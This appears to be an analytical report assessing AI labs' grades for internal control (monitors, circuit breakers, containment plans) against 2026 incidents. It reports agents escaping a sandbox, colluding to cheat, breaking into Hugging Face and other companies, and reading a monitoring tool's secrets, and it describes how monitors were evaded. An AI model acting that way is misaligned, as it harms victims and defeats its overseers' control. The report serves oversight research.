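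Choosing the limit is hard. The invented lab's monitor, which wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, raises about 60 false alarms an hour. Suppose the breaker halts every agent in the company whenever there are 70 flags in an hour. If the false alarms arrive at random, they will trip it about 17 times a week. Raising the limit to 80 cuts this to about once a week, but an agent whose misbehaviour adds ten flags in an hour will then trip the breaker only about 12% of the time.

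Counting flags separately for each agent works better. If an agent takes 100 actions an hour, three false alarms in the same hour are very unlikely, so three flags are a good reason to stop it. Across the whole lab, this rule would still cause about 15 false stops a week, but each would interrupt one agent instead of all of them. The rule could miss misbehaviour spread across many agents with only one or two flags each, so a lab would probably want a lab-wide limit as well.

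OpenAI has disclosed a slower version that depends on people. Under the rules it published on 18 August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

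An important strength of this rule is that the activity stops if nobody can work out what is going on. But an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, and an agent that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions in that time. The rule also relies on staff doing what the company expects of them, whereas Guidelight's criterion calls for an automatic halt. A score of 2 seems fair.

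OpenAI evidently sees the limits of this approach too. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published eight days later, gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal.

The company has also been unusually open about the drawbacks of monitoring. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A lab that couldn't get more chips would have to run about a sixth less research to make room for monitoring. Monitors can also stop a model when nothing is wrong. OpenAI made the first monitor for its long-running model deliberately cautious, and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

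That monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm looks false. Leaving the decision to the user saves a lot of time, but the user is also the person who most wants the task finished. The later arrangement, in which safety and security staff respond to the worst alerts, is therefore safer.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The low rating seems to be partly due to luck, because the command timed out. The replays are encouraging, but they are mostly evidence that OpenAI can catch the kinds of misbehaviour it has already seen.

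Anthropic scored 3 for circuit breaking. It later added a real-time monitor to its tests, but this is closer to a gate than a circuit breaker because it reacts to a single forbidden action rather than a surge of flags.

### Safeguards left switched off

Gates and circuit breakers only help where a lab has turned them on, and a circuit breaker can't trip on work that isn't monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI says it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads".

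Chan and Manning, research fellows at the think tank GovAI, warned at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that labs often run models internally without safeguards. Gioino reported the briefing on 2 October. Chan said that models inside the labs had not always been through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents but did not name one.

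On its own this would be fairly weak evidence, since neither of them works at a lab. But OpenAI has admitted that it intentionally did not enable safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has also admitted that its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations' systems during testing.

Testers have a legitimate reason to turn off a model's refusals, because refusals hide what the model can do, but they have no legitimate reason to turn off the monitor that watches the model or the mechanism that halts it.

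OpenAI now appears to accept this distinction. Since August, it has required monitoring of all tests and all reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. Chan's criticism therefore describes OpenAI's practice before the summer better than its stated rules since then.

### Anthropic's 0 and OpenAI's 3

A gate or a circuit breaker deals with an agent's current action, while a containment plan deals with the model itself, which may be running in thousands of other places in the company.

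The agencies' guidance suggests that, besides covering permissions and shutdown, a thorough plan would have staff preserve the model's weights and working environment for investigators. Before restarting any agents, staff would check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all worked. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds severity scoring, practice drills and a rule that work resumes only when the organisation's leaders find the risk acceptable.

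A plan also has to account for a lab's dependence on the model it may need to withdraw. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the suspect model also reviews code and investigates alerts, switching it off would weaken the lab's defences during an emergency. The lab would need to have chosen a replacement in advance, perhaps an older model it trusts more.

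Anthropic's 0 for containment is the most surprising score in the assessment, since the company scored 3 on everything else. According to Assodigitale, Anthropic's August Risk Report discusses investigations into misaligned models and failures of control, but Guidelight gave the 0 because it could not find restricting a model's deployment among the possible outcomes.

Anthropic told TechCrunch that if it detected a model evading oversight or subverting human control, it would assess the risk to decide whether to contain the model. This allows for containment, which Guidelight did not find in the Risk Report, but it leaves open what the model may do during the assessment. Under OpenAI's rule for its worst alerts, a pause comes first unless staff can quickly rule out a real problem.

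Anthropic's caution has some merit. According to the business outlet Inc. Russia, Steven Adler of Guidelight has said there is reason to think that the leading companies' best models all show signs of misalignment to some degree. If so, a rule that withdrew any model caught getting around a restriction might soon leave a lab with no models. This supports a plan with several levels of severity, under which a model loses one permission for a minor breach and is taken offline for a serious one, but it doesn't justify leaving the whole decision until an incident happens.

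Anthropic has also suggested that it is less likely to need such measures because its guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Even if this is true, a lab needs a containment plan in case its guardrails fail. Anthropic also deliberately runs some tests without guardrails, as it acknowledged when it reviewed the summer's break-ins.

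Declining to release a model also doesn't contain it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its leading Mythos model, and did not plan to release it. Withholding the model protects the public from its misuse, but doesn't limit what the model can do inside Anthropic.

OpenAI's score of 3 is based mostly on steps it had already taken. Before the summer's better-known incidents came to light, it had paused internal use of its long-running model, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

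OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run and a significant amount of work involving Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, were both still on hold. OpenAI said all this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has a process for containing a model by restricting its permissions, suspending its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. The record supports OpenAI's claim that it has used the process, but Guidelight found no published containment plan.

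### Does past conduct count as a plan?

OpenAI arguably deserves some credit, because a company that has stopped its own research has shown that it has the technical means to do so and that its leaders will make that sacrifice at least some of the time. A written plan doesn't prove either of these things, and companies can withdraw it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

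In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape by its agents and paused training for the second time in three months, according to Gioino. The second pause makes the first look less like a one-off response to bad publicity, but the first round of repairs did not prevent another escape.

However, a pause after a break-in doesn't help the company whose systems the agents broke into. OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed some of the warning signs in late May, before the July attack, and that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident. A good plan is meant to prevent this by specifying whom to call about a problem and who has the authority to stop the work.

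OpenAI says it is strengthening its "existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan", with clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. So it already had some kind of plan, but the May warnings still didn't reach the right people. Without the plan's text, outsiders can't tell whether the instructions were poor or the staff didn't follow them.

Crediting conduct also puts labs that have avoided serious incidents at a disadvantage. They have had no occasion to demonstrate a pause, so they can only point to a written policy, which they may be reluctant to publish. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told TechCrunch that very specific public promises could expose a company to claims of deceptive marketing if it later broke them. A lab can avoid that risk by making no promises and pausing when it sees fit.

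On balance, past conduct should earn some of the marks for containment, but not most of them. OpenAI's 3 would be generous for the pauses alone, but it is easier to defend because OpenAI had also described the steps it required before restarting work. A 1 would have broken OpenAI's tie with Anthropic in the ranking.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google had published detailed plans for future controls but had shown few already in place. It told TechCrunch that the assessment did not reflect all of its safety and security measures. That may well be true, since the assessment scored companies only on public documents, but Google did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan.

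xAI, which scored 1 for containment, did not comment before TechCrunch's deadline.

Meta scored 0 on all three practices. Guidelight found no evidence that it had a containment plan or intended to adopt one. In reply, Meta would not say whether it had a plan. It pointed to its existing framework, which sets risk thresholds and covers tests for loss of containment. Such tests could help Meta recognise that a model had become dangerous, but its staff would still need to know whose access to cut off and who could order a shutdown.

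## Do the hacking incidents of 2026 bear out the finding?

Nolan's report on the grades opened with recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI models had each broken into real companies' systems during security tests. In such tests, a lab asks a model to attack a simulated target to find out how much it could help a real hacker. Guidelight graded what companies had written down, whereas the incidents show how long the labs took to notice a problem and what they did about it.

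### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that only a few of its staff could use. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. The agents were not allowed to use the internet, but they reached it on 8 July and began looking for the answers. Some identified Hugging Face as a possible source. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data, including four code repositories.

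*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of their actions, spanning four and a half days, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is one every 22 seconds on average. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a lab that reviewed its records the next day would have been too late to prevent it.

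### Who found the breach, and when?

Hugging Face was the first to discover the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, said the company had detected an intrusion by an AI agent, removed the agent and reported the matter to law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI read the news and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

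Some of the confusion comes from OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, in which OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". This is true of activity on OpenAI's own systems, but readers could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had found the breach. According to the clearer technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, an alert on 19 July concerned agents tampering with OpenAI's research systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Staff connected the two on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face again.

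Press reports disagree about the delay mostly because they start and stop the clock at different points. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, and Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* agrees. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from the start of the attack to OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI's own dates give these intervals:

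| Counting from | To the alert on 19 July | To the link with Hugging Face on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet (8 July) | 11 days | 12 days |
| Break-in starts (11 July) | 8 days | 9 days |
| Break-in ends (13 July) | 6 days | 7 days |

The 11 days are probably the most useful figure for judging OpenAI's monitoring, because the agents had already left their permitted environment on 8 July. But even this figure makes OpenAI look better than it should in one respect, since the company had received warnings before then.

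### The warnings before the attack

In late May, a team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to agents taking the same hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. This time OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day.

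This is the best evidence for Guidelight's conclusion in the three cases. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the monitoring worked and staff correctly identified the source, but the test continued. The July response was better, but the leaders in charge did not realise that the agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing warnings and failing to act on them, which seems right.

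OpenAI was also slow to stop the agents, and began halting the tests about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. In the meantime, agents gained administrator-level control of some of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these secrets belonged to the company's security monitoring tool. Guidelight had warned that misbehaving models might disable the controls on them, and these agents came close to being able to do so.

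Shutting down the research model took longer still. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version available and shut that down too. A good containment plan would include an up-to-date list of every place where a model runs, so that nobody has to search for copies during an emergency.

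Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems by itself, so none of this ended it. According to Tom's Hardware, the company took two days to do so after first detecting the intrusion. The attack ran over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

OpenAI is adding network barriers, widening its monitoring and building a tool to halt every test of a given kind at once. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what these agents had done, and the June alert came two weeks before the break-in without preventing it. Under a new rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. That rule may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring.

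Most of the evidence about OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI. Greenblatt's team, from Redwood Research and the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, had agreed to examine only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's safeguards or repairs. Still, OpenAI had little reason to invent such an unflattering account, and the dates Hugging Face gave are consistent with it.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, found worrying records that day and stopped all its hacking tests. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, which it described a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional target and had been told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

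In the most damaging incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software online that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application.

The earliest of these attacks took place in April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues that nothing in the company's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's monitoring at the time. Anthropic deserves credit for searching its records and publishing what it found, but it started looking only because another company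 had been caught out.

No Anthropic safeguard ended the attacks. The website that hosted the malicious software removed it automatically. The research model stopped when it concluded its target was real, which Anthropic took as a hopeful sign in July. But when Anthropic later reran the model from points in the same test, it usually kept attacking. The company now thinks the original outcome may have been lucky.

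Anthropic also considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure in July, but by September it had concluded that the models were reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that their targets were real. It was most worried about Mythos 5, whose behaviour changed little as the evidence became clearer, unless the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three July cases. Its new real-time monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The filters on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three attacks if Anthropic had left them on. New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two cases but missed the Mythos 5 case, the most worrying of the three. So for these incidents Anthropic's blocking tools did better than its after-the-fact detection, the opposite of what we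 would expect from the headline finding.

As well as adding real-time monitoring, Anthropic has asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the model can't reach the internet, unless the test requires internet access. It has also asked them to check that the task has a solution, tell the model plainly what is off limits, and end any run in which the model breaks those limits. METR has begun an independent investigation with wide access to Anthropic's records and staff.

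### Three cases in 141,000?

Some summaries of Anthropic's disclosure give three cases in about 141,000 test runs, which was accurate for July if "cases" means incidents. Those three incidents involved six runs, because four separate runs attacked the same company. The 141,006 runs were only those in which Anthropic believed at the time that Claude could have reached the internet, not all of its tests.

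The figure is also out of date. The correct count is now four incidents and seven runs, because Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, about seven months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September, nearly three weeks after Guidelight published its grades.

### Meta's model and Irregular's defence

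Meta's case resembles Anthropic's, but Meta has disclosed much less about it. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits The Information with breaking the story, so Meta may not have chosen when to disclose it.

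Meta promised a report once it had finished investigating, according to its statement quoted in B360's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). That report would need to establish when the break-in happened, what ended it and what Meta has changed.

The testing partner was Irregular, an Israeli security company that also ran the tests in Anthropic's four incidents. Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. An OpenAI model also attacked a real website in one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) explained on 4 August that the website happened to share a name with the fictional target and that the model had internet access by mistake.

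Irregular argues, with some justification, that these cases are different from OpenAI's sandbox escape. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, whereas the models in Irregular's tests used network access that somebody had left open. An escape like OpenAI's reveals more about how capable a model is and calls for a stronger sandbox. Checking the network settings beforehand might have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests.

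But the distinction does less to excuse the models, given Anthropic's later findings about recklessness, and it doesn't excuse the monitoring at all. A monitor should notice a model attacking a real company, regardless of how the model got online. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Nolan that in some cases "classical monitoring tools were not able to catch" what was happening. People found the incidents later by analysing the records more deeply. Lahav also said more monitoring might have helped.

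Another tester caught its incident much faster with fairly ordinary tools. On 25 July the UK government's AI Security Institute started a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access. Some of them began using outside accounts and services that were not part of the test. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute said that the models' attempts had failed and that it had found no harm to anybody outside. This was therefore a milder case, but it suggests that the three-month delay was avoidable.

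### Were the labs better at spotting than stopping?

The times in these incidents mostly do not seem to fit the idea that labs are good at spotting misbehaviour but bad at stopping it. If that were so, one would expect quick alerts followed by long struggles to regain control.

| Incident | Time before the lab or tester noticed | Time taken to respond |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 days after they reached the internet | Five and a half hours to start halting the tests, ten days to shut down the last version found |
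| Anthropic's three incidents disclosed in July | Up to about three months | Stopped further hacking tests the same day |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | The attack was long over |
| UK AI Security Institute | Up to three days | About an hour |

In every row, noticing took longer than the first response, but this doesn't prove that stopping is easier. In Anthropic's case, the attacks had already ended when it found them, so it only had to cancel future tests, which is much easier than halting an agent mid-attack. The OpenAI row also omits the warnings in May, June and early July. If the first of those counts as noticing, OpenAI noticed something wrong about six weeks before the break-in and still failed to prevent it.

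The incidents therefore support Guidelight's worry about stopping misbehaviour, mainly because of OpenAI's early warnings. But a lab that finds out about an attack after three months, or after the victim has announced it, has also failed at detection. Labs can be called "better at spotting" misbehaviour only relative to stopping it, as the low detection scores already suggested.

The incidents also showed a difference between the two detection practices, logging and monitoring, on which Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 3. Averaging the two scores hides this difference. Logging worked fairly well. Anthropic had kept the records it needed to reconstruct attacks from months earlier, and OpenAI could trace its agents' actions almost minute by minute. Monitoring was weaker because nobody was reading enough of those records in time.

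The labs ran these hacking tests without many of their usual safeguards, so it might seem unfair to judge their everyday controls by the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both say the safeguards on their public products would have flagged or blocked much of this behaviour. That is some reassurance about those products, but Guidelight was grading control of internal models.

### Why the incidents don't give a rate

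In *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, written before Meta's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Meta's case adds a third company, but it is not fully independent of Anthropic's because both involved the same tester and the same kind of mistake.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven out of the 481 million records that Anthropic searched later is about 1 in 69 million. But most of those 481 million records probably come from work in which the model had no opportunity to attack a real system, so the second rate doesn't measure how often a model attacks when it has the opportunity. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of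 the time. Although the scenario was designed to provoke the behaviour, and Anthropic is unsure how well the results carry over to real systems, they show that an event can be very rare across all of a lab's work and still be common in one particular situation.

The incidents are also a skewed sample of the labs' monitoring, because the public hears mostly about failures that somebody eventually discovered. A lab may have nothing to announce if a monitor stops an agent within seconds, and it can't announce an attack that nobody noticed. Hacking tests are an unusual setting too, since the models have instructions to attack something and strong reasons to keep trying.

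For the same reason, the incidents can't be used to rank the companies. Google and xAI are not among the three that made these disclosures, but their models may have behaved better, their sandboxes may have held, or nobody may have looked as hard. Anthropic found its incidents through a voluntary search of records, and a lab that never made such a search would have had nothing to disclose.

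## Can public documents show whether safeguards exist?

Guidelight's scorers could count only what was public, so a lab that had excellent safeguards but published nothing about them would get the same 0 as a lab with none. This is the main objection to the grades, and it matters most for containment plans, on which the five companies earned the fewest points.

There is some evidence that AI labs have plans they haven't made public. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and others are making contingency plans and running through scenarios in which a runaway AI causes havoc. A company that prepares for the aftermath of a catastrophe has probably given some thought to withdrawing a single misbehaving model, though the two kinds of planning are different.

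### Why a lab might keep quiet

Security is the most defensible reason for labs to withhold details of their safeguards. If a lab published a containment plan listing which accounts staff would cut off first, a thief could work out which ones would stay open longer. A model might learn this too, since labs train their models on public text. Anthropic left the specifics of its monitoring gaps out of its August Risk Report, and few people would want them published.

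According to Inc. Russia, the lawyer Lily Li thinks competition and the risk of deceptive-marketing claims explain some of the labs' reluctance to publish. A thorough account of internal controls would show competitors a good deal about how a lab uses its agents and how much it spends on monitoring them. The legal risk is greatest for the most useful commitments, because a promise to cut off a model's access within an hour is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may restrict access where appropriate".

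These are good reasons to keep the details private, but a lab could still confirm that it has a containment plan, name the job that has the authority to shut down a model, and say when staff last practised the plan. This information would not help a thief or a rival much, and publishing it carries little legal risk if it is true. Yet Google and Meta would not tell TechCrunch whether they had an unpublished plan.

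The absence of a published safeguard is stronger evidence that a lab lacks it when labs that have the safeguard usually disclose it. Suppose a reader initially thinks a lab is equally likely to have a containment plan or not. If 3 in 10 labs with a plan would publish it, finding nothing lowers the chance that this lab has one from 50% to about 41%. If 9 in 10 would publish it, the chance falls to about 9%. Labs are probably more willing to describe their logs than their emergency plans, so a 0 for containment is weaker evidence that the safeguard is missing than a 0 for logging.

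Guidelight argues that undisclosed safeguards give outsiders no reason to trust a lab. Outsiders can't distinguish a lab that keeps good safeguards private from one that has none. A company like Hugging Face, which could suffer if a lab loses control of its agents, has little to go on except what the lab publishes.

This is a good argument for publishing more, but a low score still isn't evidence of bad practice. The design company ZURB quotes Adler as saying that a lab without a public plan is "winging it in response to this much faster adversary". If that is a fair account of Adler's view, the view goes further than the evidence, because a lab with a private plan may be well prepared.

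### Filters that were off for eleven months

Documents can also make a safeguard look better than it is. In May 2025 Anthropic said it was using "real-time classifier guards", automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers as they occur. The company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its filters for biological weapons were off for its outside contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the Risk Report, although most press coverage led with something else. The 133 million chats average roughly 400,000 unfiltered chats a day.

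Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report about nine months into the lapse. The report lists the same kind of filter among the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons. An outsider grading the company from documents that month would have found the safeguard described in two places and given it full credit.

The May 2025 document said that some users could have access without the filters, so a careful reader would have known that coverage was incomplete. But Anthropic had not planned this gap. According to ai.rud.is, the company hadn't noticed it earlier, and later revised upward its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". Its risk assessors had apparently been relying on filters that were off for part of its traffic.

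The filters are not among the six practices Guidelight graded, so the lapse doesn't change any scores. But the same lapse could easily happen with a monitor or a circuit breaker. The people who write a risk report know what the company decided to do, but they may not know how every system is currently set up.

Anthropic did not have to reveal any of this, as thezvi noted with approval. thezvi would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to disclose them. Voluntary disclosure creates a problem for anybody who grades labs on public documents, because the grades reward concealment if a company loses marks for admitting a fault but not for hiding it. Guidelight rewarded disclosure in at least one case, when OpenAI's containment score improved after the company gave more detail about its response to the Hugging Face break-in.

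Freedman and Hadfield (2026) complain more broadly in Fortune that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman runs the organisation Fathom, and Hadfield is a professor of AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. Their complaint is fair for Anthropic but overstated for the others. Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and The Information broke the story about Meta. The complaint applies better to faulty safeguards than to attacks, because the victim of an attack may notice it, whereas hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have known that a filter was off.

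### What METR saw inside four labs

The evaluation nonprofit METR tried a different approach in early 2026, persuading Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to give it internal access. Guidelight graded these four companies and xAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, explains that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, agreed with it which private details could become public, and then wrote the public report.

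METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

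Opportunity depended largely on monitoring. METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and an intruder could disable or fool them. METR was reassured that the most advanced models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gave monitors useful information to check.

One METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model, and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, and METR says that with access they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Since a model would have had to plan in writing, METR thought it would be very hard for the models of the time to do the same.

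METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

These findings agree fairly well with Guidelight's grades on detection. Guidelight gave the four participants between 1 and 3 out of 5 for monitor efficacy, which fits METR's account, in which monitors catch real misbehaviour but vary in quality. Guidelight's researchers also feared that a misbehaving model might disable the controls on it, and METR's test inside Anthropic makes that more credible. The agreement is more meaningful because METR had evidence that Guidelight did not.

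METR was more optimistic about stopping a model, but it judged whether a company could shut down a rogue deployment if it made this a high priority. Guidelight looked for evidence that the company had worked out in advance when and how to do so. A company might be able to shut down a model and still lose days deciding whether to do it or searching for copies of the model, as OpenAI did in July.

The Frontier Risk Report can't confirm Guidelight's ranking, since METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR made other concessions too. Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that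 mattered little to the overall assessment.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced these choices. Still, none of the companies had the right to approve the public report, although some had that right under earlier arrangements. METR stands by its conclusions and says the redactions it didn't flag were unimportant to those conclusions.

Even with inside access, METR had to rely on the companies' own statements for some things. Part of its case for monitoring models' written reasoning (the chain of thought) was that the companies said they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. That statement did not rule out accidental training. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained on the chain of thought by mistake in some of its runs.

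### Checking a risk report against internal data

METR later compared one of Anthropic's public documents, the August Risk Report, with what was happening inside the company. From mid-August to late October, it analysed internal data on how fast Anthropic's models were improving and interviewed employees. It also read the public and private versions of the report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

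The August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI).

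These two estimates measure different things, so they could both be correct. Anthropic compared its research with and without help from AI, while METR compared progress in two periods, whatever the cause. METR's own reading of the report alongside the private data is stronger evidence that the report understated the acceleration.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's public reasoning about AI-driven research. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the subject, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

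Guidelight could draw on the August Risk Report, mainly for its information on monitoring and containment. METR's criticism concerns the pace of research, so it gives little reason to doubt the monitoring figures. But it shows that a company can publish 186 pages and still leave readers with too mild an impression, and that correcting this may take someone with access to the private data.

Readers have a similar difficulty checking METR's own work. METR says Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, and thezvi adds that these redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details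 were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

These grounds are reasonable, and a lab might give similar ones for keeping its containment plan private. Readers still have to take someone's word, but METR had less to gain from a flattering account than Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public.

### Guidelight's own interests

Guidelight wrote the Control standard, chose which practices to grade and did the grading. In American corporate accounting, by contrast, one body writes the rules, private firms audit companies' accounts, and another body inspects the auditors.

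People tend to think that criteria they designed measure the right things. A lab that kept its agents safe in some other way, perhaps by giving them very little access to anything important, might get less credit than it deserved. But the practices that three US agencies recommended in October overlap considerably with Guidelight's criteria, so its list doesn't seem eccentric, and letting the companies choose the criteria would be worse.

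Adler's equity in OpenAI is a more conventional conflict of interest. It could gain value if OpenAI looks safer than its rivals, and OpenAI tied for first place. The score most open to suspicion is OpenAI's 3 for containment, which Guidelight gave largely for past conduct. A 2 would have left OpenAI with a C+ but slightly behind Anthropic, and a 1 would have lowered its grade to a C. Even with a 0, its average would have been 2.0, ahead of Google's 1.5. So favouritism on this score could have created the tie with Anthropic, but not OpenAI's lead over the other three companies.

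There is no evidence of favouritism, and Adler's reputation as a critic of the labs is also a reason to be harsh. Two people score each company separately, which limits the effect of any one person's interests. It would still be better if Adler gave up the equity or took no part in scoring OpenAI and its competitors, if that isn't already the arrangement.

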